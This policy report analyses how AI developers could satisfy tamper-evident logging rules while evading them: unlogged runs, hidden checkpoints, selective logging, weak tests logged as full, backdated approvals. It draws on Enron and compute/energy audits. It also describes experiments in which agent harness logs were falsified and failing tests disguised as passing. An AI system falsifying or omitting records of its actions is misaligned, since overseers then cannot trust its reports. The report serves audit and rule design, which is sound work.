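# How AI developers could satisfy tamper-evident logging rules while evading their purpose

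## What a tamper-evident log shows and what it leaves out

A tamper-evident log is a record in which a reader can detect any later alteration, deletion or reordering of entries. Cryptographers had the main techniques by the end of the 1990s. A company that trains large AI models would enter every training job, saved model, safety test and approval in such a log, and an inspector who arrives a year later could read the history as the company wrote it at the time.

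Tamper-evident logging rules are meant to let outsiders find out what a company built and whether it tested the system before using it. A company can follow the wording of the rules and still defeat that purpose, because the log only reveals tampering with existing entries. It doesn't reveal events that nobody logged or entries that were inaccurate when written.

### From training run to release

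A large model is stored as a very big file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by passing data through the model on thousands of accelerators (specialised AI chips), often for weeks. A run is one execution of a training or testing job. During a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that it can restart the job after a hardware failure and compare the model at different stages. Shorter runs then start from a chosen checkpoint and teach the model to follow instructions, write code or refuse certain requests. These runs produce their own checkpoints.

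Next, testers take a checkpoint and measure what it can do, including what it could do in the hands of someone dangerous. Their findings depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full abilities through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Finally, someone with authority reads the results and approves the model for release or for use by the company's own staff.

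A useful log would have an entry for each of these steps. The entry for the start of a run should record the starting checkpoint, the versions of the code and data, and the machines involved. A second entry, made when the run ends, should record why it ended and how many chip-hours it used (a chip-hour is one accelerator available or working for one hour). Every checkpoint needs an entry with its fingerprint and the run that produced it, so that a reader can trace its lineage, the recorded chain of earlier checkpoints and runs. A test entry should identify the exact checkpoint, the version of the test, the elicitation and all the results. An approval entry should name the approver and record the time, the checkpoint and the evidence the approver had.

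The rest of this report uses an invented company, Developer A, as its example. Developer A has 100,000 accelerators and releases one model during the audit period, a 90-day quarter. Its accelerators can supply 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours in that time. In this example, its log contains an entry of every kind just described, and every cryptographic check on the log succeeds.

### How the chain works

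A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone changes the file, even by one character. In a chained log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n−1)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, they must recompute entry 41 and every entry after it, because each entry contains the hash of the one before.

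Rewriting the hash chain may be difficult for an outsider who has broken into the system, but the company that runs the log can do it in a few seconds. The log therefore needs a third component, a copy of the latest hash held by a party beyond the developer's control. The hash is a single short string, and if anyone rewrites the chain, the new final hash will not match the outside copy.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a log that needs a secret key to produce valid hashes. In tests on ten-entry logs, five kinds of tampering were each tried 100 times, and all 500 attempts were detected. But the attacker in those tests did not have the key. A developer that runs its own compliance log would ordinarily have it, so the result is reassuring about tampering by intruders but nearly irrelevant to tampering by the developer.

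*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measures what each layer contributes, using a log of 10,000 events with tampering at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed them at the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Sealing entries in batches, with one hash computed over each batch, closed that gap. The log's keeper could still create a fork, which is a pair of internally valid versions that can be shown to different readers. Detecting a fork requires an outside anchor, because each version looks valid on its own.

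To protect a log's integrity, the drafter of a logging rule has to require the developer to deposit a copy of the log's latest hash with an outside party, and has to specify how often. The developer can still rewrite anything entered since the last deposit.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A tamper-evident log can show integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since they were made. It doesn't show that the log is complete, with an entry for every event the rule covers, or that the entries truthfully describe what happened.

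Financial auditors have long distinguished "occurrence" (recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the books include every event), a distinction that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes in the international auditing standard ISA 315. Auditors test occurrence by tracing an entry back to the event it records. To test completeness, they start from the event, or from someone else's record of it, and look for the entry.

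If Developer A trains a second model in a rented data centre and doesn't log it, its log is incomplete. If it makes ten attempts per task but enters "full test, 100 attempts per task", its log contains a false statement, which the hash chain preserves with a timestamp. All the hashes still match in both cases.

### Why a valid log can contradict a claim but cannot support one

Zhao and colleagues prove this for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email. Their running example is a firm that states "a person approves every external email". They distinguish three possible audit outcomes. The records contradict the claim if they establish that an authentic action broke the policy. They support it if there is evidence that they captured every relevant action and that each one conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the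 missing record.

The proof assumes two kinds of writer. The audited party writes and signs its own records; it may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them.

1. Imagine a world in which the claim is true, and look at all the records the auditor would read in it.
2. Add one action that violates the policy. The audited party leaves it out of its log, and it touches nothing that an independent writer records.
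3. The claim is now false, but the auditor reads exactly the same records as before.
4. A sound method of judging gives the same verdict on the same records. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, so the method can never return it.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cover only the submitted entries. The omission at step 3 doesn't change those entries, so all of these checks still pass.

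Suppose Developer A claims that "every model we trained this quarter went through the full safety test before anyone used it". The claim would be false if the company had also run 1,000 accelerators for the whole quarter (2.16 million chip-hours, or one percent of its capacity) on a model that it never logged or tested. An auditor with only the log could not tell whether this had happened.

It is easier to disprove a claim from a log than to confirm one. Suppose a company claims that it safety-tests every checkpoint before staff use it, but its log shows staff using a checkpoint on day 70 and the safety test starting on day 75. Those entries contradict the claim, whatever else is missing from the log. Disproof is harder when the violation is an absence. If the log has no approval for a release, that contradicts "every release had an approval" only if the approval log is complete; otherwise,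 someone may have approved the release and lost the record. Zhao and colleagues treat that case as undecidable and report the lost record as a separate failing. A drafter can avoid this problem by making the missing entry itself a breach.

A sceptic could fairly say that the proof only restates its premise: if a violation can happen without leaving a mark anywhere outside the company, no record will reveal it. The argument is still useful because it shows that everything depends on whether that premise holds. Testing it means finding out how many records that the developer does not write would be affected by an unlogged training run, and adding more cryptography to the developer's own log cannot help with that.

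### The 28 falsified runs

An experiment supports the argument. In *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao and colleagues cite, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that runs an agent, passes its requests to tools and records what happened. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, then made aider write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

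The test environment kept a second log, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model and of the processes that started on the machine. The researchers compared the two logs, counting items that appeared only in the outside log as omissions and items that appeared only in the harness's log as fabrications. This comparison found all 28.

Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a later, harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the records existed, and the method detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another, which used a separate set of records in five formats, it detected 109 of 115 alterations, but the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records, so that false-alarm rate is less trustworthy.

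Even a careful reader would apparently often miss the alterations. One model examiner flagged 49% of altered records as altered, along with 5% of clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The two models that were asked directly whether a record was faithful could not tell records with a missing reply from honest ones.

Some gaps were accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran exactly as released, dropped tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs in one set. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection, but the resulting record still looked orderly. An auditor of AI developers should expect similar gaps, and so should ask questions about a missing entry before treating it as evidence of evasion.

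Another test examined whether the logged content was true. In 14 runs, the researchers inserted software that changed any failing test result into a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's record. The outside log of model traffic then contained the same false line as the harness's record, so the two agreed even though both were wrong. The process log contained the test program's own exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A second record helps only if it captures the event itself rather than repeating the first record's account.

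### From agents to developers

Both works are about agents' logs, but their arguments also apply to logs of model development. Replacing "email" with "training run", "checkpoint" or "test", and "agent" with "developer", leaves each step of the proof valid, as long as the developer writes the log and can leave things out. The hash chain fails here too, because it computes hashes over whatever its keeper enters, whether the keeper is a piece of software or a company.

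The model assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, whereas a developer might well record a test it did not run. Invented entries make it even harder to use a log to support a developer's claims. They have little effect on using it to contradict those claims, since companies rarely invent evidence against themselves.

The experiment's encouraging result applies much less readily to a developer. A harness has to call its model and act on its machine, so an outside log placed at those two points records nearly everything. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest. A developer has many buildings, suppliers and teams, with no single point through which every training run must pass. However, a sizable training run uses many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to keep out of other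 parties' records. The result of 28 out of 28 is a reason to want someone other than the developer to keep a record of the same events, but it doesn't estimate how often such a record would catch a developer.

### What the law requires now

The closest thing to a tamper-evidence requirement is a September 2026 working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which Zhao and colleagues discuss. It says that audit records of AI agents must be tamper-evident. The draft is not law and binds only people who choose to implement it, and it concerns agents in use.

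Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It covers the operation of high-risk systems, so it does not extend to the training history of a general-purpose model. Zhao and colleagues observe that, even within its scope, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

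In the United States, Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors introduced in July. Its record-keeping duties attach to paperwork that already exists:

- A large developer would have to keep the unredacted report of its annual compliance audit for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.
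- A developer that redacts a publication would have to keep the redacted information for at least five years.
- The very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to keep each independent assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, as would the assessor.

The bill would also give auditors and assessors substantial power through timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. But its sections on reporting, audit and verification do not require developers to log runs, checkpoints or tests as they happen, or to make logs tamper-evident. A developer that never logged a run would have no entry to retain or hand over. The text may yet change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative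 Lori Trahan was reworking the bill, with new audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help to build other AI systems.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information the company supplies, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out material deception. They consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. For now, then, an auditor who reads a developer's log will mostly have to trust that it is complete.

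Three states have acted ahead of Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that existing laws require incident reports to include little more than the date of the event and a brief summary.

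None of the duties described above requires a tamper-evident record of model development. But incident reporting is only one part of the three state laws, so a drafter should check each statute for retention clauses before assuming it has none. A drafter should also check the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is a more natural place for rules on development records than Article 12. Two other federal proposals, the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, impose no duties unless Congress passes them.

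### Five routes around the log

A developer could satisfy a logging rule while evading its purpose in five main ways, all of which leave the chain of hashes intact. These methods overlap in practice. For example, an unlogged run will also produce unlogged checkpoints. Auditors should still test for each method separately, because each leaves traces in different places.

| Route | What the auditor finds in the log | The gap it uses |
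|---|---|---|
| Unlogged parallel development | A tidy history of one project; a second project, perhaps at another site or in a related company, has no entries | Completeness: the log cannot reveal a run that nobody entered |
| Off-book checkpoints | The run is there, but some of the weights it saved are not | Completeness: an entry for a run does not fix how many copies came out of it |
| Logging only chosen runs | Successful or harmless-looking runs and tests, entered once the results were known | Completeness: nothing set out beforehand which runs there would be |
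| Weak tests recorded as full ones | A test entry with the right title and a reassuring score, after little elicitation | Truth of content: the hash preserves the description, whatever the quality of the work |
| Backdated or pre-signed approvals | A valid signature, with a date that fits the rule | Truth of content: the chain fixes the order of entries, and the acts they describe may have come earlier or later |

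## Deciding which companies and sites the log must cover

A developer can comply with a logging rule while leaving out work done at a company the rule doesn't bind. If Developer A's researchers train a second model at a sister company outside the rule, Developer A's log can be complete and accurate without mentioning that model. The rule's drafter therefore has to decide first which companies must log their runs, checkpoints, tests and approvals, and at which sites.

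Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a company can try to look less indebted by borrowing through an entity its accounts leave out. The best-known failure is Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001.

### How Enron left entities out of its accounts

When a company consolidates another entity, it adds that entity's assets, debts, gains and losses to its own accounts. Enron did a lot of business with special purpose entities, which are companies, partnerships or trusts with one narrow job. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, the findings of a committee of Enron's own board, explain when a company could leave such an entity out:

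- An independent owner had to invest at least 3% of the entity's assets and keep that money at risk throughout. Money that somebody had guaranteed did not count.
- The independent owner had to control the entity.

An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from outside investors. It could borrow the other $97 million on the company's guarantee, and the company's balance sheet would show none of that debt.

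Enron relied on this rule for a partnership called Chewco. Since 1993, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they shared control, Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy CalPERS out for $383 million, and it needed a new partner or JEDI's debt would move onto its own balance sheet. Chewco was to be that partner, with Michael Kopper, an employee in Enron's finance group, as its manager. Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors, found none, and put the money together like this:

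1. Barclays lent Chewco $240 million, and Enron guaranteed the loan.
2. JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
3. The last $11.5 million, almost exactly 3% of the total, went in as equity. Kopper supplied about $125,000. The other $11.4 million came from Barclays through two shell companies, in documents worded so that the bank could call the money a loan and Enron could call it equity.
4. Barclays wanted security for that money, so $6.6 million of cash from JEDI went into reserve accounts pledged to the bank.

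Because of the pledged cash, Chewco failed the 3% rule. Even if a bank loan could count as equity, at most $4.9 million, about 1.3% of Chewco's capital, was still at risk. Enron should have consolidated Chewco from the start. It should also have consolidated JEDI, whose treatment depended on Chewco's.

The control condition was less clear, and Powers and colleagues could not say for certain whether Enron controlled Chewco under the standards of the time. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, had first proposed to run Chewco himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Kopper, a subordinate too junior for that rule to cover, took his place. A drafter should be wary of any control test that a company can pass by naming a more junior employee in the documents.

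Fastow ran the next two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, with the board's approval. They made more than 20 deals with Enron between June 1999 and June 2001. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold them interests in seven assets, and it later bought back five. Other deals were supposed to be hedges. In the first, a subsidiary of LJM1 promised to cover Enron's losses if Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, fell in price. The subsidiary had $3.75 million in cash and about $80 million in Enron stock, against an obligation worth $104 million, so it started with negative equity and could pay Enron only if Enron's share price held up. LJM2 then supplied the outside equity for larger vehicles of the same kind, the Raptors. Powers and colleagues believed that hedges like these inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters, and found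 that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

On 8 November 2001, Enron announced that it would consolidate Chewco, JEDI and the LJM1 subsidiary retroactively. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), its filing with the securities regulator, gives the new figures (in millions of dollars):

| Year | Net income as reported | Net income restated | Debt as reported | Debt restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
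| 1997 | 105 | 9 | 6,254 | 6,965 |
| 1998 | 703 | 590 | 7,357 | 7,918 |
| 1999 | 893 | 643 | 8,152 | 8,837 |
| 2000 | 979 | 847 | 10,229 | 10,857 |

Net income for the four years fell by $591 million. Including the three entities in the accounts removed $499 million, nearly a fifth of the profit originally reported, even though the loans and trades were unchanged. The rest came from audit adjustments that Enron had earlier set aside as immaterial. All of the extra debt came from Chewco and JEDI. (The debt figures are year-end balances, so they can't be meaningfully added together.)

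The two sources give slightly different figures for how much of the cut came from Chewco and JEDI in 1997 and 1998. Enron reports $45 million for 1997 and $107 million for 1998, while Powers and colleagues report $28 million and $133 million. Their figures for 1999 and 2000 are the same.

### The rules that replaced the 3% test

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3% test in January 2003 with Interpretation No. 46. The new rules concern variable interests, which are stakes whose value rises or falls with an entity's fortunes and can include loans and guarantees as well as shares. If an entity has too little equity at risk to finance itself, or if its shareholders lack real power over it, a majority of the votes no longer determines who must consolidate it. The rules presume that equity below 10% of assets is too little, unless the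 company can show otherwise.

At first, whoever stood to absorb most of the entity's expected losses had to consolidate it. That test was also numerical, and some banks avoided it by selling outside investors a small note that would absorb most of the losses their models predicted, while keeping much of the risk of larger losses. In 2009 the Board changed the test again. A company must now consolidate such an entity if it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and bears losses or receives gains that could be significant to the entity. The company must keep reviewing whether it meets this test as arrangements change.

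Chewco would have had little chance of staying off Enron's books under these rules. Its equity at risk was far below 10%, Enron had guaranteed its largest loan, and an Enron employee, Kopper, ran it. The rules also treat a company's officers and employees as its likely agents, so Kopper's being junior to Fastow would have mattered much less.

### A control test for AI projects

A logging rule can apply the same idea to computing and model weights as well as money. The drafter should apply the test to each project, because two companies may work together on one model and compete on everything else.

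| Question | What points to the developer | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the computing? | Its staff choose the data, the size of the run or when to stop, or can start and stop jobs | Staff loans between companies, permissions on the job scheduler, project approvals |
| Who receives the weights? | It gets a copy, exclusive use, or an option to acquire either | Licences, purchase options, file transfers |
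| Who pays if the project fails? | It has lent, guaranteed or promised money or computing that it would not get back | Loan agreements, guarantees, cloud credits, minimum-purchase contracts |

A developer should log a project as its own if it directs the computing and either receives the weights or would bear the financial loss if the project failed. This applies wherever the machines are, including rented data centres and cloud accounts in another company's name. A developer that receives weights from a run it didn't direct should log the checkpoint when it arrives, with whatever history the supplier can provide, before any of its staff use the model.

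The drafter should depart from the accounting rules where two parties share power. If neither can act without the other's consent, the accounting test may let both avoid consolidating, which is how JEDI stayed off Enron's books before Chewco. Accountants have a good reason to avoid counting the same debt twice, but two companies logging the same run does little harm. The rule should therefore require both to log it, or require them to name one as the company that keeps the log.

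Every quarter, the developer should also log its answers to the three questions and a list of the entities with which it shares researchers, chips, weights or funding. A loan guarantee for an unlisted entity would show that the list is incomplete.

The definition of a breach should not depend on intent. Powers and colleagues never learned whether Chewco's shortfall came from carelessness or self-interest, because Kopper and others declined to discuss it. An inspector of AI companies could easily meet the same refusal.

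### What the state laws mean by "affiliate"

The three state laws on frontier AI already use the term "affiliate" for related companies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended this year, opens its definition with the same words, and California's SB 53 defines the term in the same way.

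These definitions help determine which developers are large enough for the heavier duties. Under the Illinois act, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reads SB 53 as counting affiliates' revenue the same way. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced New York's computing-based definition of large developers with a revenue test. An affiliate's revenue can therefore bring a developer under the heavier duties, but that doesn't oblige anyone to log the affiliate's runs. The Illinois act doesn't require developers to log any runs. Its retention duties cover audit reports and the unredacted versions of published documents.

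A drafter could borrow the definition and attach a logging duty to it, but two problems would remain. The Illinois act doesn't define "control", so it is unclear whether a company with 30% of the shares and a contract that lets it run the project has control. The disclosure statement that the act requires from large developers starting in January 2027 also covers only part of the corporate structure. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a publicly traded one must name anyone who owns 50% or more. Neither has to list the subsidiaries and ventures it holds stakes in, where an unlogged run is more likely.

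Other parts of these laws are more useful for drawing a boundary. In Illinois, a "person" can be a joint venture or a group of people acting in concert, and a developer is anyone who trains a frontier model "or initiates the training" of one. SB 53 covers those who "trained or initiated the training", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under that wording, a company that orders a training run from somebody else may count as a developer even if it doesn't operate any of the chips.

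### Four constructed cases

All four cases are invented, and they all involve Developer A.

Developer A wholly owns a foreign subsidiary that rents 5,000 accelerators for the quarter, or 10.8 million chip-hours. Developer A's researchers design the runs, and Developer A uses the resulting model and pays the rent. Developer A is the answer to all three questions, so its log must cover the runs and the rented site. The subsidiary is also an affiliate under the state definitions. A carelessly worded rule could still miss the subsidiary, because a duty on "the developer" may bind only the legal entity that releases the model.

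Developer A owns 30% of a joint venture and two investment funds own 35% each, so the funds can outvote it. But Developer A's head of research chooses every run, the venture licenses its weights only to Developer A, and Developer A has guaranteed the venture's debts. Under the control test, Developer A's log must cover the venture's runs. The venture might not count as an affiliate under the statutory definition, though, because Developer A has a minority of the votes. In that case, if the venture trained a frontier model but had little revenue, Illinois would require it to provide a basic transparency report when it deployed the model and to report critical safety incidents, but would not require the annual audit. The state could reply that the three owners were a group acting in concert, but it would have to win that argument.

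If the venture instead had its own research staff, kept its weights and borrowed on its own credit, Developer A would be only an investor. A 30% stake and a board seat wouldn't bring the venture's runs into Developer A's log.

Suppose a contractor uses its own chips to train a model for Developer A, which specifies the data, the model's size and when training stops. Developer A pays monthly, even if the model turns out badly, and receives the weights at the end. Developer A's log must cover this project but not the contractor's work for other customers. The same would apply if the contractor were paid only on success. The contractor would then bear the loss if the model turned out badly, but Developer A would still direct the computing and receive the weights. If the contractor instead sold Developer A a licence to a model it had already built for itself, Developer A would need to log only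 the arrival of the weights and what it did with them afterwards.

*A start-up bought after its run.* A start-up trains a model between January and March with its own staff and its investors' money. Developer A buys the company in June. None of the three answers pointed to Developer A during the run, so Developer A was right to leave the run out of its log. On the day of the purchase, Developer A needs to log an opening entry for every checkpoint it acquires, containing the checkpoint's hash, any records the start-up kept, and a note of any missing history. It should then test the model before its staff use it.

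In this last case, the auditor should mainly check the dates. Suppose Developer A had lent the start-up its chips in January, held an option to buy the company at a fixed price, and had its own staff help choose the runs. The project should then have been in Developer A's log from January. Enron's asset sales had a similar pattern. In three of the deals where Enron later bought an asset back, Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the LJM partnerships from loss, though they thought some of the repurchases might have more innocent explanations. An auditor of Developer A should therefore read the loans, options and chip agreements from before the run as well as the purchase contract. Illinois also requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owner, which gives the auditor another date to compare.

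### Where the accounting precedent fails

Enron had annual audits and its money left a trail, which gave its auditors advantages that an AI auditor won't have. When the board asked about Chewco in late October 2001, after press reports, Enron's staff and lawyers found a letter agreement from December 1997. It specified $6,580,000 for the two reserve accounts, and Kopper and an Enron officer had signed it.

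Even so, nobody acted on that letter for almost four years. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, reviewed Chewco in 1997 and traced the cash payment from JEDI that had funded the reserve accounts. Andersen's chief executive later testified that the firm had not known about the pledged cash. The committee could not compel outsiders to help, and the LJM partnerships refused to give it documents. A logging rule should therefore forbid a developer from joining a covered project unless its partners first agree to open their records of that project to the auditor.

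Weights are much harder to trace than money because a developer can copy them at almost no cost and no bank has to approve or record the transfer. If a friendly company receives a checkpoint for free and trains it further, there may be no invoice, loan or guarantee for an auditor to find. Chip inventories and supplier records may still reveal the computing used, but a short training run on an existing checkpoint needs very little computing.

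An unlogged run is also harder to correct afterwards than misstated accounts. Enron could restate its 1997 accounts in 2001 because the banks and partnerships had kept records of what they paid. If a joint venture deletes its checkpoints without ever testing them, nobody can run those tests after a ruling that it belonged in the log. Entities on the developer's quarterly list should therefore keep their own tamper-evident logs from the start of any sizable shared project, even if the developer believes the project falls outside the boundary, so that an inspector who disagrees has records to examine.

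### The burden on genuine partners

Most partners of an AI developer are not fronts for it. A start-up may train on cloud credits from a larger company, and a university laboratory may share a researcher with one. A boundary wide enough to include these partners could cost them money and expose their plans to a competitor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that, while SB 315 was before the legislature, opponents argued that its definition of "frontier" models could cover more companies than lawmakers intended. A broad definition of related companies would invite the same complaint.

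The control test avoids much of this burden because it depends on facts about a project. A start-up that chooses its own runs and keeps its own weights stays outside Developer A's log, even if Developer A gave it the credits. The start-up would appear on Developer A's list, and it would keep its own log for a sizable shared project. It would not have to show that log to Developer A, and could deposit the hashes with an outside party and open the entries only to the auditor.

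It would also help to set a minimum size, which might exempt projects that use less than 216,000 chip-hours in a quarter, or 0.1% of Developer A's capacity. But companies can plan around any fixed threshold, as Chewco's planned equity of almost exactly 3% suggests. A developer could stay under the limit by splitting a run of one million chip-hours among five entities that use 200,000 each. To prevent that, the rule should add up all the computing in a model's lineage, whichever companies supplied it. A short run that starts from a large model's checkpoint would then count as part of the large project.

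An independent company that builds a large model jointly with Developer A would still have to keep detailed records and admit an auditor, even if neither company had anything to hide. Sparing honest partners this burden is hard because an auditor can't tell an honest joint venture from a sham without seeing those records.

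## Comparing logged runs with total computing and energy use

Once a rule settles which companies and sites the log must cover, an auditor can look for missing runs at those sites. An unlogged run still uses chip time, so the auditor subtracts the chip time that logged work accounts for from the total the developer had available, and asks the developer to explain the rest.

### The subtraction

1. Count the chips. The list should come from purchase and lease records and from serial numbers read off the racks, since a count taken from the log would repeat the log's omissions.
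2. Multiply each chip by the hours it was installed during the period.
3. Subtract the chip-hours that the log gives for training, including experiments and tests.
4. Subtract logged customer use, the time that chips spent running finished models to answer requests.
5. Subtract idle time that the developer can document, for example with repair tickets.

What remains is the residual:

residual = available − logged training − logged customer use − documented idle time

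For Developer A, the invented company, the quarter looks like this:

| | Million chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 216 | 100% |
| Logged training, experiments and tests | 120 | 55.6% |
| Logged customer use | 60 | 27.8% |
| Documented idle time | 22 | 10.2% |
| Residual | 14 | 6.5% |

A gap of 6.5% may look like ordinary bookkeeping error, but it is large enough to hide a serious model. The size of a training run is usually given in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 of them a second, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. If Developer A's chips achieve 40% of the theoretical rate, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the residual could hold

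14 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used to train AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. The residual is therefore large enough to train a model of that class. It is twice the 10^25 operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but only a fifth of the 10^26 above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model.

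To reach 10^26 operations within the quarter, Developer A would have to hide about 69 million chip-hours, nearly a third of its capacity. But the same 6.5% residual over five quarters would add up to 70 million. An auditor who accepts that residual each quarter could miss a single run that lasted all five, so unexplained chip-hours should carry forward until someone explains them.

Converting chip-hours to operations gives only a rough figure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a job's utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical rate that it achieves, can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. At 15% utilisation, the residual would be about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is under the European threshold. At 50%, it would be about 2.5 × 10^25, which is over it. The auditor should therefore do the subtraction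 in chip-hours and convert to operations only to judge how much a gap matters.

### What an innocent residual looks like

Some residual is normal because jobs crash before anyone records their end, chips sit idle between jobs, and new machines may appear in the inventory a week before they work. The auditor should ask for the residual broken down by building and by day, because the pattern helps distinguish these causes from a hidden run.

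The 14 million missing chip-hours average about 93 minutes per chip per day across all of Developer A's chips, which crashes and waiting could plausibly explain. The same total would keep about 6,500 chips busy for the whole quarter. If the missing hours come from one block of linked chips in one building, the developer needs to give a much fuller explanation, because large training runs need many chips working together over fast connections and are hard to assemble from minutes scattered across a company.

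However, most of the records behind this breakdown come from the developer's own scheduling software, as does much of the evidence for idle time. The developer could therefore hide an unlogged run by reporting its computing time as idle. Electricity meters can partly check such reports.

### Repeating the check with electricity

A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. If an auditor knows both figures, the meter reading gives an estimate of how many chip-hours were busy:

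busy chip-hours = (energy used − idle power × available chip-hours) / (busy power − idle power)

Suppose each of Developer A's accelerators draws 700 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle. These figures are also invented. An auditor would measure the real ones on the developer's own servers while those servers ran known jobs.

The log implies 180 million busy chip-hours (120 million for training and 60 million for customers). The chips should have used 129.6 gigawatt-hours over the quarter if the residual was also idle, or 138 gigawatt-hours if it was busy. A reading of 138 gigawatt-hours would mean 194 million busy chip-hours, 14 million more than Developer A logged.

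The check is most useful against false claims that chips were idle. If Developer A had used its 22 million "idle" chip-hours for a secret run, the meters would show another 13.2 gigawatt-hours. A site-wide meter can also expose machines missing from the inventory, provided they draw on the same electricity supply.

But the estimate is sensitive to the power figures. If the busy chips actually drew 747 watts, a difference of less than 7%, an honest Developer A with an idle residual would also use 138 gigawatt-hours. A real auditor could easily be wrong by that much. As Baker and colleagues explain, a chip's power use depends on the kind of arithmetic, how much data moves in and out of memory, the clock speed and the temperature. A meter for the whole building also picks up the cooling and networking equipment, whose share the auditor must estimate and subtract. Meters on each server leave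 a smaller margin of error but cost more to install.

Even a perfect energy reading would only set a limit on how much activity could have taken place. The energy total would be the same whether fourteen million busy chip-hours had gone into training a new model, answering customers or simulating the weather. The pattern of power use over time can help to tell training from customer use, but Baker and colleagues regard it as a supplement because it is too coarse to reveal what kind of model a developer was training. To learn that, an inspector needs some trace of the work itself.

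### Shavit's design: finding a run by sampling chips

Shavit (2023) proposed a way to get one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Much of the later work on verifying AI development builds on this design, which has three parts.

In the first part, the chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy the model weights in its memory and store a hash of this snapshot where the owner can't change it. A large model is split over many chips, so each snapshot captures only a piece of it. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load other weights just before each snapshot.

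The second part is a training transcript, which the developer keeps for every run. It contains the training data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the developer must produce the transcript that led to it. Re-running the whole job would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would re-run a few randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints and see whether the results roughly match the saved checkpoints. This would happen on a sealed set of machines that both sides trust, so the inspector would never see the raw data.

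The third part is a directory of who owns every chip, which lets inspectors choose chips at random. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. The physical check is necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, though rarely without leaving damage.

Shavit also works out how many chips inspectors would need to check:

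s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of Tm days.
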